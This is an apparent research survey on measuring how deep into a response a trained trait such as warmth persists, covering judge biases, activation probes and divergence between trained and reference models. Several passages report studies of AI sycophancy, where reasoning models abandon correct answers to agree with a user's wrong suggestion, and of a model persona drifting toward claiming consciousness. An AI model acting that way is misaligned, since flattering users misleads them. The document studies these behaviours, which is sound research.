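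*Judging the Judges* (2026) tests whether longer responses deserve their higher scores by comparing each response with a version padded with filler and with a truncated version. A judge that favours length for its own sake should choose the padded version, and one that recognises completeness should reject the truncated one. Claude slightly preferred the unpadded response and chose the complete one over the truncated one 96% of the time. Length can also affect a judge's accuracy. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), four judges generally became less accurate on longer outputs in three datasets, but some became more accurate in another.

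### Correcting scores for length

Researchers often use regression to remove a preference for length. Yuan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation*, fit judge scores with an equation of this form:

score = constant + method + model + b × length + error

"Method" and "model" adjust for how the text was generated, and b is the number of points by which the predicted score changes with each extra unit of length. The researchers then set b to zero to get the score the equation would predict if length made no difference.

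The length correction removes real trait expression if the trait itself makes responses longer. Suppose a warmth-trained model averages 250 tokens per response and its reference averages 200, the trained model leads by 15 points, and b is 0.12 points per token. The correction takes 6 points off the lead. That is right if the extra 50 tokens are padding, but if they are reassurance that the training added, the correction removes part of the trained warmth as if it were a judging error.

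The problem is worse on a cumulative curve, because the length of an opening is also its position. Setting b to zero would remove the linear part of the trend the researcher wants to measure. Segments of about 50 tokens don't have this problem, since their lengths differ little and don't depend on position. For openings, it is safer to estimate b by adding neutral filler to the same text, because any change in the score then comes from length alone.

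### A rating model with a term for position

Educational researchers separate the quality of a text from the strictness of its raters with the many-facet Rasch model. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, apply it to ratings of news summaries from 1 to 5:

log[P(score = c + 1) / P(score = c)] = θ_i − ρ_r − δ_d − τ_c

The left-hand side is the log-odds that the rater chooses one score rather than the one just below it. θ_i is the underlying quality of text i, and ρ_r is the severity of rater r. δ_d is how hard it is to score well on quality d, such as coherence, and τ_c is how hard it is to move from score c to the next. If θ is 1.5, ρ is 0.5 and the other terms are zero, the log-odds are 1, so a rater choosing between those two scores would pick the higher one 73% of the time.

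A study of a single trait doesn't need δ, but it does need terms for position:

log[P(score = c + 1) / P(score = c)] = θ_i − ρ_r − τ_c − β_t − γ_rt

θ_i is how strongly passage i shows the trait. β_t is the extra strictness that all raters share at position t, and γ_rt is how much rater r departs from that shared amount. Both β and γ are zero at the first position, so their values elsewhere are changes from that position. If β is 0.4 at a later position, the log-odds in the example fall from 1 to 0.6, and the chance of the higher score falls from 73% to 65%.

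Ordinary data can't separate θ from β, because each passage appears at only one position. Suppose the ratings at token 300 are lower by 0.5 on this scale. The model fits equally well if every passage there has a θ lower by 0.5, or if β is 0.5 and the passages are as warm as the earlier ones. With more responses, we can measure the total fall more precisely, but we still can't tell how much of it comes from θ and how much from β. Adding raters shows whether some drift more than others (γ), but if they all become stricter together, the shared change still looks like a change in the trait.

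A batch experiment in *AMEL* (2026) had the same ambiguity. When items were ordered from clearly good to clearly bad, the judges' share of "no" answers rose from 7% at the third position to 100% by the fourteenth. The rise could have come from a change in the judges or from the worse items at the end. When good and bad items were interleaved, the experiment detected no significant trend.

Subtracting the reference model's curve removes only changes in the judge's strictness that apply equally to both models' text. If a very warm opening makes the judge harsher on what follows, the effect will be larger for the trained model, and subtraction won't fully remove it.

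### Moving the passages

To separate the trait from the rater's standard, a researcher has to show the rater the same passage at different positions. The rater scores each passage in three settings: alone with the user's message, in its original place in the response, and moved to another position. In the last two, the rater sees the whole response with the passage marked. Model raters get each passage in a separate call, and human raters get the passages in random order. No passage has a label showing where it came from.

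In a constructed example, half the passages come from the openings of responses and half from around token 300. The average scores are as follows.

| Source of the passage | Scored at the opening | Scored at token 300 | Scored alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 70 | 65 | 72 |
| Token 300 | 63 | 58 | 65 |

In their original places, opening passages score 70 and passages from token 300 score 58, a fall of 12 points. Moving the opening passages to token 300 lowers their score to 65, although their words are the same, so the rater effect is 5 points. The remaining 7 points, the gap between 65 and 58 at the same position, are therefore a difference in the trait. The scores for passages rated alone also differ by 7, which supports the split.

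The drop divides cleanly into a rater effect and a trait effect only because both kinds of passage lose 5 points at the later position. If the later passages scored 60 at the opening instead of 63, they would lose only 2 points when moved. The rater effect would then be 5 points and the trait effect 7, or 2 and 10, depending on which passages the researcher used. Reporting that range would be better than reporting a single split. The precision of the estimate also depends on the number of passages. If the change caused by moving a passage has a standard deviation of 15 points, 100 passages give a standard error of 1.5, so a 5-point effect would have a 95% interval of about 2 to 8.

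A moved passage has to make sense in its new place. "Once you've done that" would be confusing at the start of an answer, and the rater might mark it down for that reason. Using self-contained passages avoids this problem, as does keeping the passage in place and varying the amount of neutral text before it. One can also adapt the matched insertions of Huang and colleagues by putting a warm and a neutral version of the same sentence at each position. If the two versions' scores differ by 30 points at the opening but only 20 at token 300, the rater has become less sensitive to warmth, and the trained model's lead would appear to shrink by a third even if the real difference in warmth stayed the same.

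### Anchor passages

To check whether the rater's standard changed during the weeks of scoring, which moving passages doesn't reveal, the researcher chooses a fixed set of anchor passages and has the rater score them again at regular intervals. Because the anchors never change, a lasting shift in their scores has to come from the rater. If the anchors average 60 early in the run and 57 late, and the rater scored the openings first, 3 points of any measured fall are drift. If the rater scored the passages in random order, the drift would affect all positions about equally.

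*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses human-labelled anchors to decide whether a product or its judge has changed. In all 60 test runs, the method detected a change of judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash and never attributed the change to the product. It uses a statistical test designed for continuous checking. An ordinary significance test, repeated after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

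The number of anchors needed depends on the smallest shift the study needs to detect. In Sunkavalli's audit, scoring 20 essays under both versions would have caught each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, but the 19-point shift needed about 100 essays. The anchors should also resemble the rest of the material. In one comparison by Zhang and Yang, Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on a purpose-built anchor set but by only 0.11 on ordinary proposals. This suggests that a depth study should draw its anchors from real responses, at every position and every level of the trait.

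The judge should receive anchors as ordinary items, not as scored examples in the prompt. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding a reference answer marked as worth 5 points changed about 45% of GPT-4o's scores on two benchmarks. Listing the rubric from 5 to 1 rather than 1 to 5 changed 20% to 24% of its scores on four benchmarks. The whole prompt, including the order of the rubric, therefore has to be the same for every passage.

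## Reading the trait from the model's activations at each position

A judge needs at least a sentence to score, and its standard can shift from one part of a response to another. A model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, provide a value at every token without a judge. Each token passes through a stack of layers, often a few dozen, and each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for that token. A probe is a simple classifier or formula that estimates a property, such as warmth, from one of these lists. One pass over a finished response produces all the readings, so a depth curve takes little compute, but interpreting the readings is harder than producing them.

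### Computing a trait direction

The usual starting point is a trait direction, the difference between average activations on text that shows a trait and text that does not. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, computed such directions for seven traits, including apathy, humour and optimism, in three open models. For each trait, they used five instructions that called for it and five that called for its opposite, and had the model answer 20 questions under both kinds. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers, and the researchers kept those that reached 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. At each layer, the direction is

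v = (average of h over answers with the trait) − (average of h over answers with its opposite)

where h is an activation that represents one answer. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies the same kind of formula to 53 traits. To read the trait at token t, a researcher projects that token's activation onto the direction:

reading(t) = v · h(t) / |v|

In a constructed example, each activation has only two numbers. Warm answers average (4, 5) and cold ones (1, 1), so the difference v is (3, 4) and its length is 5. A token with the activation (2, 3) has a reading of (2 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 5 = 3.6. The warm average has a reading of 6.4 and the cold average 1.4, so this token lies 44% of the way from cold to warm.

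A researcher can instead train a probe, for example by logistic regression, which also adjusts for how much the activations vary within each group. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions between a variance-adjusted one and the plain difference of averages, for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that changed the model's behaviour most when added to its activations was closer to the plain difference than the direction that detected the concept best. A probe can therefore be very accurate because it picks up something that merely accompanies the trait.

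### Which tokens to average

The prompt and the response each have many tokens, so h depends on which ones the researcher uses. Wu and Henriksson computed three versions: the average activation over the prompt's tokens, the average over the response's tokens, and the activation at the last prompt token. They used the response average in their experiments.

The prompt average is a poor choice for a trait direction because the two sets of prompts contain different instructions, such as to be humorous or to be serious, and the direction would partly measure their wording. The last prompt token has a clearer use, because it comes just before the model starts to write. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) uses activations there to capture the context before generation, and the response average to capture the explanation as the model expressed it. *Neural Transparency*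 (2025) reads a trait at the last token of the system prompt to predict how strongly later responses will show it, and suggests that averaging over more tokens may add noise.

Results from a single token can depend heavily on which token is chosen, though. Chat models mark the start of the assistant's turn with several formatting tokens. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026), mood directions taken from one of these tokens steered the model successfully about 73% of the time, compared with 99% for directions from another. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports better results from averaging over tokens than from using only the last one, whose activations are sensitive to position and punctuation. That study steered which language a model used, so its result may not hold for traits.

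For a depth study, the response average is the best default because it includes every part of a response, but it gives long parts more weight than short ones. A 30-token opening supplies a tenth of the average in a 300-token answer, so the direction will mostly reflect how the trait appears in the body. A researcher can avoid this by computing a direction for each 50-token window and comparing the directions before choosing one.

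### Expressing, preparing or reading

A high reading at token t can mean that the response has just expressed the trait, that the model is about to express it, or that the model is representing text it has read. Suppose the warmth reading is high after the words "A second fail stings" in the driving-test answer. The cause could be the sympathy in those words, the encouragement that comes next, or the user's unhappy message, which is still in the model's context.

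Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, tested whether a model's activations at the end of a prompt predict features of the response it has yet to write. The six features included the response's length, the animal a story would feature, and the option the model would choose after some reasoning. They trained small neural networks as probes on four instruction-tuned models and their base versions, all now old. The probes beat chance on every feature, including on prompts from other datasets. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models had a plan, because a probe could, for example, correctly predict long answers by recognising requests for essays.

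*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes a clearer case of planning, from work by Lindsey and colleagues. Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it". A feature for the word "rabbit" became active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the new line, and the line then ended in "rabbit". Activations could similarly reflect a warm sentence some way before its first word, and a depth curve would then place the warmth too early.

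Dong and colleagues also followed two features through the response: the story's animal, up to the token before its name, and whether an answer to a medical question would be correct. Probe accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose towards the end. They suggest that the model begins with an outline, then concentrates on local word choice, and finally has enough context to make the outcome clear. But they trained the probes on prompt activations and reused them at all the later positions, so the information could still have been there in the middle in a form these probes didn't fit. Training a new probe at each position would help to distinguish between these explanations.

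Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on a conversation in which a user gradually leads Qwen 3 32B to describe itself as conscious. They measured the model's activations along the Assistant Axis, a direction that separates the default assistant from other characters. In one run, they stopped the activations from moving far from the assistant end while the model was writing, but left the user's tokens alone. Compared with an ordinary run, the readings changed a great deal on the model's turns but hardly at all on the user's turns. So while the model is reading the user's turns, the axis seems to represent the user and not the persona the model has been adopting.

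In their other experiment, they edited the results that a model stores for earlier tokens and uses when it writes new ones. They shifted the stored results for the model's own past replies by about 15% along the same axis, without changing the text. Asked "who are you?", the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten samples, and the edited one called itself a language model in all ten. On 12 other questions, a score for the conscious persona fell from 5.5 to 2.1 out of 9. A persona reading at one token may thus be partly carried over from earlier tokens. Beckmann and Butlin describe both experiments as preliminary.

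Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) give larger-scale evidence that trait directions respond to other people's words in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*. They built directions for 385 traits from responses that Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct wrote in character. They then gave the model quoted dialogue from 256 fictional characters, which they had not used to build the directions. They compared each character's average activation with every direction to get a trait profile, and checked the profiles against ratings by the public. The median correlation was 0.33 over all the traits and 0.40 over the 195 best-defined ones. The correlation reached 0.77 for Michael Corleone from *The Godfather*.

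The correlation was negative for 7% of the characters, which Geng and colleagues attribute to characters whose speech differs from their nature. Little John's blunt lines, for example, gave a cold and selfish profile, although people see him as a warm companion. The directions had picked up how the characters talked. This is encouraging for measuring local expression, which also concerns how a text sounds, but it is a problem for measuring the model's own tendency. At token 300 of a warm answer, the reference model could also give a high reading because the previous 299 tokens are warm.

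### Thirty tokens before a commitment

*Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) reports one of the existing measurements closest to a depth curve from activations. The study covers four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In each test, a user chats for several turns, often about something personal, then asks a multiple-choice science question and suggests a wrong answer. Duszenko kept only questions that the model answered correctly more than half the time without this pressure.

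To find where a model gave in, Duszenko resampled its reasoning after each sentence, as Bogdan and colleagues did, with 20 completions each time. A sentence's importance is the difference it makes to the share of correct final answers:

importance(k) = share correct without sentence k − share correct with sentence k

A sentence with an importance of at least 0.5 is a "sycophantic anchor". In one example, a user whose grandmother lost her village to a tsunami suggests an answer that includes tidal waves. The model reasons correctly until its fifth sentence, where it cites the village as a reason to prefer the user's answer. The logarithm of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the suggested answer's probability drops from +5.4 to −2.4 at that sentence.

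Duszenko then trained a separate probe for each of the 30 token positions leading up to an anchor, and another for the last token of the prompt. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, so guessing scores 50%.

| Model | End of the prompt | At the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.1% | 72.9% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 66.7% | 78.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.2% | 74.1% |
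| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68.3% | 76.8% |

Accuracy rose by 8.5 to 17.8 points between the prompt and the anchor, and it rose five to eight times as fast over the last five tokens as over the first five. Duszenko concludes that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning and that the prompt does not determine it. The first claim is well supported, but the second is too strong for three of the models, whose prompt probes scored between 63% and 68%. In the smallest model, the probe already beat guessing by 18 points at the end of the prompt, more than two thirds of its final lead.

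Some of the increase could also come from the words themselves, because by the end of an anchor sentence the model has often written that it is leaning towards the user's answer. Duszenko therefore compared probes with a classifier that used only word frequencies, and counted any sentence with an importance of at least 0.2 as an anchor.

| Model | Activations | Words only |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.9% | 76.7% |
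| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2% | 75.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% |

Only in the Llama model were the activations a much better guide to the trait than the words. In Falcon, the words were the better guide. Duszenko suggests that the information in Falcon, which combines a transformer with another design, is stored in components that the probes didn't cover. However, the paper says that Falcon's main results come from layer 34 and elsewhere that probes at that layer perform exactly at chance, so it is hard to draw any conclusion from the Falcon figures.

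Duszenko also used probes to predict how strongly the model leaned towards the user's answer, a measure closer to a graded trait such as warmth. Linear probes explained 14% to 46% of the variance, and small neural networks explained 48% to 74%. A trait direction is linear, so it could miss much of a graded trait even where the activations encode it.

The design depends on sycophantic responses ending in an answer, because it measures each probe's position from the sentence that commits the model to that answer. A warm response has no such sentence, so a researcher studying warmth would have to measure from the start of the response. Sharp rises at different tokens would then average out to a gentle slope, as steps in forecast curves do, so a rise like Duszenko's could disappear from the plot even if it happened in every response.

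Counting backwards from each warm sentence instead would show how far ahead a warm sentence can be predicted, but not how far into the response the warmth extends. Each sycophantic conversation in Duszenko's data supplied more than a dozen anchors to count back from on average, so anyone copying the design should split the training and test data by conversation.

### A weak reading may come from the wrong token

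In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues found that activations from the same model on the same text can give a very clear or a poor reading, depending on which token they come from. They cut the responses in harmful and harmless conversations to 500 tokens and collected activations every 25 tokens. At each point, they took one activation from the last token of the response so far and another after inserting the assistant header, the few formatting tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. This gave them 600,000 training examples and 60,000 for validation.

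In models from several families, including Llama, Gemma and Mistral, a linear classifier identified harmful responses with more than 99.5% accuracy from activations at the header, but did substantially worse at the last generated token. Within the header, the part that names the assistant's role often gave the clearest reading, and a plain line break gave a weaker one. In plots of Llama 3.1 8B's activations, harmful and harmless responses moved further apart in deeper layers at the header but became more mixed at the last generated token. Probing only the generated tokens might therefore have suggested that information about harm fades with depth.

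Nobody has tested whether warmth or curiosity can be read from a header in the same way, and there are reasons to doubt it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to safety training, which repeatedly teaches models to refuse right after the header. Character training may instead act on tokens throughout a response, in which case its effect would have no reason to concentrate at the header. This would be easy to check by comparing readings from an inserted header, a line break, the last generated token and the average of the latest segment.

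Even if the header worked for traits, its reading might reflect the text so far rather than what the model will do next. When the researchers inserted a header into a harmful response, a DeepSeek model in the same study often failed to refuse, but the probe still detected nearly all the harm from the model's activations. Similarly, a header reading after a warm paragraph could be high even if the model was about to write a cold one.

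### Personas across turns and in the first tokens

*The Assistant Axis* has the largest set of persona readings over time, and Beckmann and Butlin used its direction. The researchers had three open models answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, such as a ghost or a consultant, with five versions of the instructions. The direction is the default assistant's average activation over response tokens minus the average for the characters. The researchers then followed the models through 100 conversations on each of four kinds of topic, with up to 15 turns per conversation.

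The models stayed near the assistant end of the axis in coding and writing conversations, but not in therapy-like or philosophical ones. The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in where the next response fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variance in how far it moved from the previous response. The position therefore depends mostly on what the user has just written, and a steady drift over turns may partly reflect increasingly unusual requests. A change of subject within a reply could shift a warmth reading in the same way.

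Each point in these curves is an average over a whole reply, so the study doesn't show how far into a reply the trait extends. In ordinary chat responses, the main components of variation between characters accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variance in the activations. The researchers think the rest probably reflects content and syntax. A reading at a single token will therefore be noisy, and a token-by-token curve needs to average over many responses or over neighbouring tokens.

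*As X, Do Y* (Xu, 2026) looked more closely at the point where a response begins. The study used three small models and prompts that combine a persona with a task, such as Warren Buffett recommending a book. For each pair, Xu ran four prompts: one with the persona and the task, one with only the persona, one with only the task, and one with generic versions of both. Xu then subtracted the activations for the generic prompt to get separate effects for the persona and the task.

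At the last prompt token and the first two generated tokens, the separate effects of the persona and the task nearly add up to the effect of the combined prompt. Xu replaced the combined prompt's activation at one of these positions with the sum and measured how much this changed the model's predictions for the next ten tokens. At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, the median KL divergence was 0.033 at the last prompt token, 0.005 at the first generated token and 0.013 at the second. It was larger at later layers, reaching 0.371 at layer 14 for the last prompt token. So near the start of a response, a researcher can subtract the task's effect from a persona reading, at least in the early and middle layers. Xu didn't test later positions.

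Xu also removed the persona's effect at the last prompt token to see whether the response depended on it. Words typical of the persona appeared in 16 of 24 responses (66.7%) before the removal, 15 (62.5%) after it, and 1 (4.2%) when the prompt didn't include the persona. The samples are small, but the contrast is clear. Xu explains that later tokens can still draw on the persona's description in the prompt, so a strong reading at the last prompt token doesn't show that the rest of the response depends on it. A trained trait might behave differently, because there is no description to draw on and the changed weights act at every token.

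### Directions that don't carry over to other positions

Plotting a curve from one trait direction assumes that the direction means the same thing at token 20 and token 300, which is sometimes false. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) tested probes trained at one token position on another without retraining. They worked well in Gemma-2-2b, were near chance in Llama-3.2-3b and gave no significant result in Qwen-2.5-3b. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) had more success with probes that predict whether code is correct. These still worked when the token positions varied at random, though less well than at fixed positions, and late positions were the most informative.

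*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a direction can even reverse, so that statements a model represented as factual at the start of a conversation are represented as non-factual at the end, and vice versa. This happened to statements related to the conversation, while the representation of general knowledge mostly stayed the same. If a warmth direction rotated in this way during a long response, the readings would fall even if the response stayed just as warm.

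A researcher can check for this by training probes at some positions and testing them at others. The table shows a constructed example. Each number is the AUC for telling warm segments from neutral ones.

| Trained on | Tested on tokens 1–50 | Tested on tokens 251–300 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens 1–50 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Tokens 251–300 | 0.64 | 0.88 |

The late probe shows that the warmth is still there at token 251 but in a different form. The early probe alone would suggest that most of it had gone by then. If both probes had scored about 0.62 on the later tokens, the information would be weaker there, or at least harder for a linear probe to find. If all four scores had been about 0.9, one direction would be enough to measure the whole curve. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) points out that a fixed probe's failure on new text or formatting doesn't establish that the information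 is missing.

### Pooling and the size of activations

The way a probe combines tokens can also create a trend. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and found that probes trained on short inputs often failed on long ones. Averaging over all tokens dilutes a short harmful passage in a long text, and a probe that learned which tokens to weight heavily gave false alarms on long texts. Designs that used the highest-scoring token, or the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, worked better.

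Those designs suit a search for one harmful passage. In a depth study, averaging over all the tokens so far would turn local expression into a cumulative score, with the same lag after an early peak. A maximum over the tokens so far could never fall, so it would not show a trait fading. It is better to average over fixed-size windows, such as ten tokens, and plot each one separately.

Ordinary tests may not reveal a poor choice of token or layer. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct. Averaging over the response tokens held up better on new kinds of data than using a single token. The choice of layer had a similar effect. On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on a middle layer scored 0.63 and one on the last layer 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On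 datasets outside the training data, they scored 0.46 and 0.26. With long outputs, the middle-layer probe's score fell from 0.32 to 0.03. A warmth probe that does well on short replies may therefore need a separate test on long ones, which are the only replies with late positions.

Raw readings also depend on the size of the activations. In the models that Sadeghi and Becker studied, the average variance per dimension was about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma, so a reading of 3.6 in one can't be compared directly with a reading of 3.6 in the other. Size can also distort comparisons within a model. If all the numbers in an activation grow by 20% between token 20 and token 300, the warmth reading also grows by 20%, even though their proportions stay the same.

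Dividing each reading by the activation's length removes this effect, but it can also hide real growth in the trait's component if the total length grows faster. Another option is to express each reading in standard deviations of the same model's readings on neutral text at the same position. Reporting both versions shows whether the shape of the curve depends on the choice.

### Text already in view

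A probe, like a judge, does better with more text, and later tokens have more text before them. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) shows that this effect can be large. Its texts came from several copies of a model, each steered with its own fixed vector while it wrote, and a classifier tried to identify which vector had been used from the activations at each token. Accuracy was close to chance on the earliest tokens and much higher on later ones. The activations also became more similar to the correct vector along the text, although the steering stayed constant.

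Comparing the probe with a text-only classifier shows how much of the rise in the probe's AUC comes from the words. The classifier should receive exactly the text that precedes each token, and it should be trained and tested on the same responses as the probe, with the same precautions against learning the topic. If the probe's AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.90 over 200 tokens and the text classifier's rises from 0.60 to 0.88, almost all of the increase is visible in the text. If the probe does much better than the classifier early in the response, the model may be preparing to express a trait that has not yet appeared. A weak text classifier would exaggerate this difference, so a word count alone is not an adequate baseline for a trait such as warmth.

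A stricter control is to run the trained model and its reference on identical text and subtract one set of readings from the other. The text in view is then the same for both, so it can't explain the difference by itself. *The Balloon Effect* (2026), which studies how traits pass from one model to another through training data, uses this design. It runs a model with a trait and a control model over the same answers, and averages the difference in their activations over all the answer positions. For a depth curve, one would keep the difference at each position instead:

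difference(t) = v · (h_trained(t) − h_reference(t)) / |v|

The choice of text affects the readings. The constructed example below gives readings for both models as they process a warm answer and a neutral one.

| Text | Position | Trained model | Reference model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm answer | Token 20 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Warm answer | Token 300 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 1.5 |
| Neutral answer | Token 20 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
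| Neutral answer | Token 300 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

On the warm answer, most of the trained model's reading also appears in the reference model, so that part comes from the text. Training adds 1.5 at both positions. On the neutral answer, training adds 1.5 near the start but only 0.2 at token 300. In this example, the effect of training lasts only while the text stays warm. We could not have seen this from either model's own responses.

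The comparison requires one direction that works in both models. *The Assistant Axis* gives some reason to expect this. The researchers ran the base version of Gemma 2 27B on text that the instruction-tuned version had written, and found nearly the same main components of variation between characters in both versions. Character training could still rotate a particular trait's direction, and the difference would then reflect both a change in the trait and a change in how the model represents it. To check for this, a researcher can compute the direction separately in each model from the same texts and repeat the subtraction with each direction. If the difference fades at different positions in the two resulting curves, the activations alone aren't enough to determine how far into the response the trait extends.

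## Comparing the trained model with its reference and exchanging their openings

Running the trained model and its reference on the same text also produces two sets of next-token predictions. Researchers can compute the divergence between these predictions without a judge, rubric or trait direction, so they can plot it by position after any kind of training. The plot shows where the two models would write differently, but not whether the trained model would write more warmly. To learn that, researchers need to have both models generate text, and it helps to have each model also continue the other's opening.

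### Divergence by position outside refusal

*Sparse but Critical* compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. One training recipe, SimpleRL, restricts how far the model can move from where it started, and the other, DAPO, allows more change. The trained model wrote answers to competition problems, and both models then processed those answers. The measure at each token is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

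JS = ½ KL(π_base ‖ M) + ½ KL(π_trained ‖ M)

M is the average of the two models' distributions. Unlike KL divergence, this measure is the same whichever model comes first, and it can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. In the earlier example with "Sorry" and "Sure", it is 0.28 at the first position.

Divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions with DAPO and more than 98% with SimpleRL. Average divergence was high at the start of a response, lower through the middle and slightly higher at the end. The researchers link the early peak to the choice of approach and the late rise to the formatting of the answer and the decision to stop. Individual responses varied widely, with high divergence at scattered points throughout. Position was measured as a proportion of response length, so the curve doesn't show how many tokens into a response the divergence extends.

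The shape of the curve also depended on the type of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the same base model diverged more across the whole response, though still most near the start. Maiya and colleagues used preference training followed by supervised fine-tuning, so their models might also show a broad change, but this is a guess until someone plots the curve for them.

The researchers then tested whether the few divergent tokens matter. One model wrote the answer, but the other chose the token wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. The table gives results on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

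| Recipe | Main writer | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base model | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Trained model | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base model | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Trained model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

A small share of tokens therefore accounted for nearly all the benefit of training. Accuracy changed gradually as the researchers allowed more swaps, counting from the start of the answer, and even the first few swaps had a measurable effect. Most substituted tokens looked reasonable, and a human reader would often have considered them interchangeable with the originals.

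A trait study could copy this design by letting a warmth-trained model choose the first ten divergent tokens in the reference model's reply, then scoring the rest for warmth. The effect might be smaller than in mathematics, where one bad step can ruin a solution, because a reply can still be kind after one brisk word.

### What the divergence is about

High divergence may have nothing to do with the trait. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tests whether positions of high divergence reveal how two models behave differently. The models were the preview and stable versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the score at each token was

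score = KL / (H₁ + H₂)

where H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of the two distributions, a measure of how unsure each model is. Dividing by them favours positions where both models are fairly confident but disagree. At the highest-scoring positions, the researchers sampled 20 short continuations from each model and had a judge model describe the differences.

Most differences were in formatting or minor wording. In a reply to someone who wanted an anniversary message, the preview version began the next part with a heading all 20 times, and the stable version used bold type all 20 times. Both then offered much the same romantic messages.

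The use of tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9% between these versions, so the method was partly detecting a real change in formatting. But character training may also change formatting, and formatting tokens could then rank above the tokens that carry the trait.

The same paper describes a Gemma model that other researchers had trained to assume its user is a woman. Two methods that compare response texts, without using divergence, missed this assumption on 1,000 ordinary prompts. They found shorter answers and occasional repetition, which were side effects of the training. Only 57 of the prompts were well suited to revealing the assumption, and it rarely appeared even on those. Measuring a character trait likewise requires prompts that are suited to bringing it out.

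Low divergence late in a response can be just as misleading. In this constructed example, the next word at token 200 can be warm or neutral, and the table shows the probability each model gives to a warm word.

| Text so far | Trained model | Reference model | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.003 |
| Neutral | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.83 |

After 200 tokens of warm text, the reference model is almost as likely as the trained one to continue warmly, so divergence is close to zero even though local expression is high. The second row shows that training still has a large effect at this position, but this effect would not be visible in the trained model's own warm responses. If the trained model had also given a warm word a probability of 0.05 after neutral text, the first row would be the same. Divergence on the trained model's own text therefore can't distinguish a trait that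 the model would restore from one that only follows from the opening.

The KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole responses equals the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over text from the first model. If the first ten tokens contribute 90% of the sum, most of the models' direct disagreement occurs there. The rest of their responses can still differ greatly because it follows from different openings.

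### Preferences that show in the first half

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that measured refusals, extended the idea of shallow alignment from refusals to general preferences. They trained reward models to identify the preferred response in each pair from the UltraFeedback dataset, then repeated this with only the first part of each response. They averaged the accuracy over helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness.

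| Share of each response kept | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.8825 |
| 40% | 0.87 |
| 30% | 0.855 |
| 20% | 0.795 |
| 10% | 0.705 |

Guessing would give 0.5, so the first tenth gave about 54% of the accuracy above chance. A similar test on responses written by people gave a similar result, so the pattern is not just a product of how language models write. Reward models trained on full responses scored 0.701 on a standard benchmark, compared with 0.706 when trained on half of each response and 0.671 when trained on a quarter.

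These results don't show that the second half lacks information about which response is better. If a response is equally helpful throughout, either half is enough to judge it, and the researchers didn't train a reward model on second halves alone. Half a response can also be hundreds of tokens long, so an effect confined to the first half could still extend much further than is typical for refusal.

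Preference training on shortened responses improved a chat model when the first half of each response was kept, but not when only the first quarter was. Before this training, Llama 3.1 8B won 21.5% of comparisons with a baseline model, after adjusting for length. Its win rate was 24.9% after training on full responses, 25.2% after training on the first half, and 21.1% after training on the first quarter.

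The researchers also compared a preference-trained Llama 3 model with its reference on 1,000 instructions. The KL divergence between the two models was high for early tokens and much lower for later ones. They then had the trained model write the first t tokens and the reference model write the rest, and scored the results with a reward model. At the same total divergence from the reference model, these hybrid responses earned higher rewards than responses generated by blending the two models' predictions at every token.

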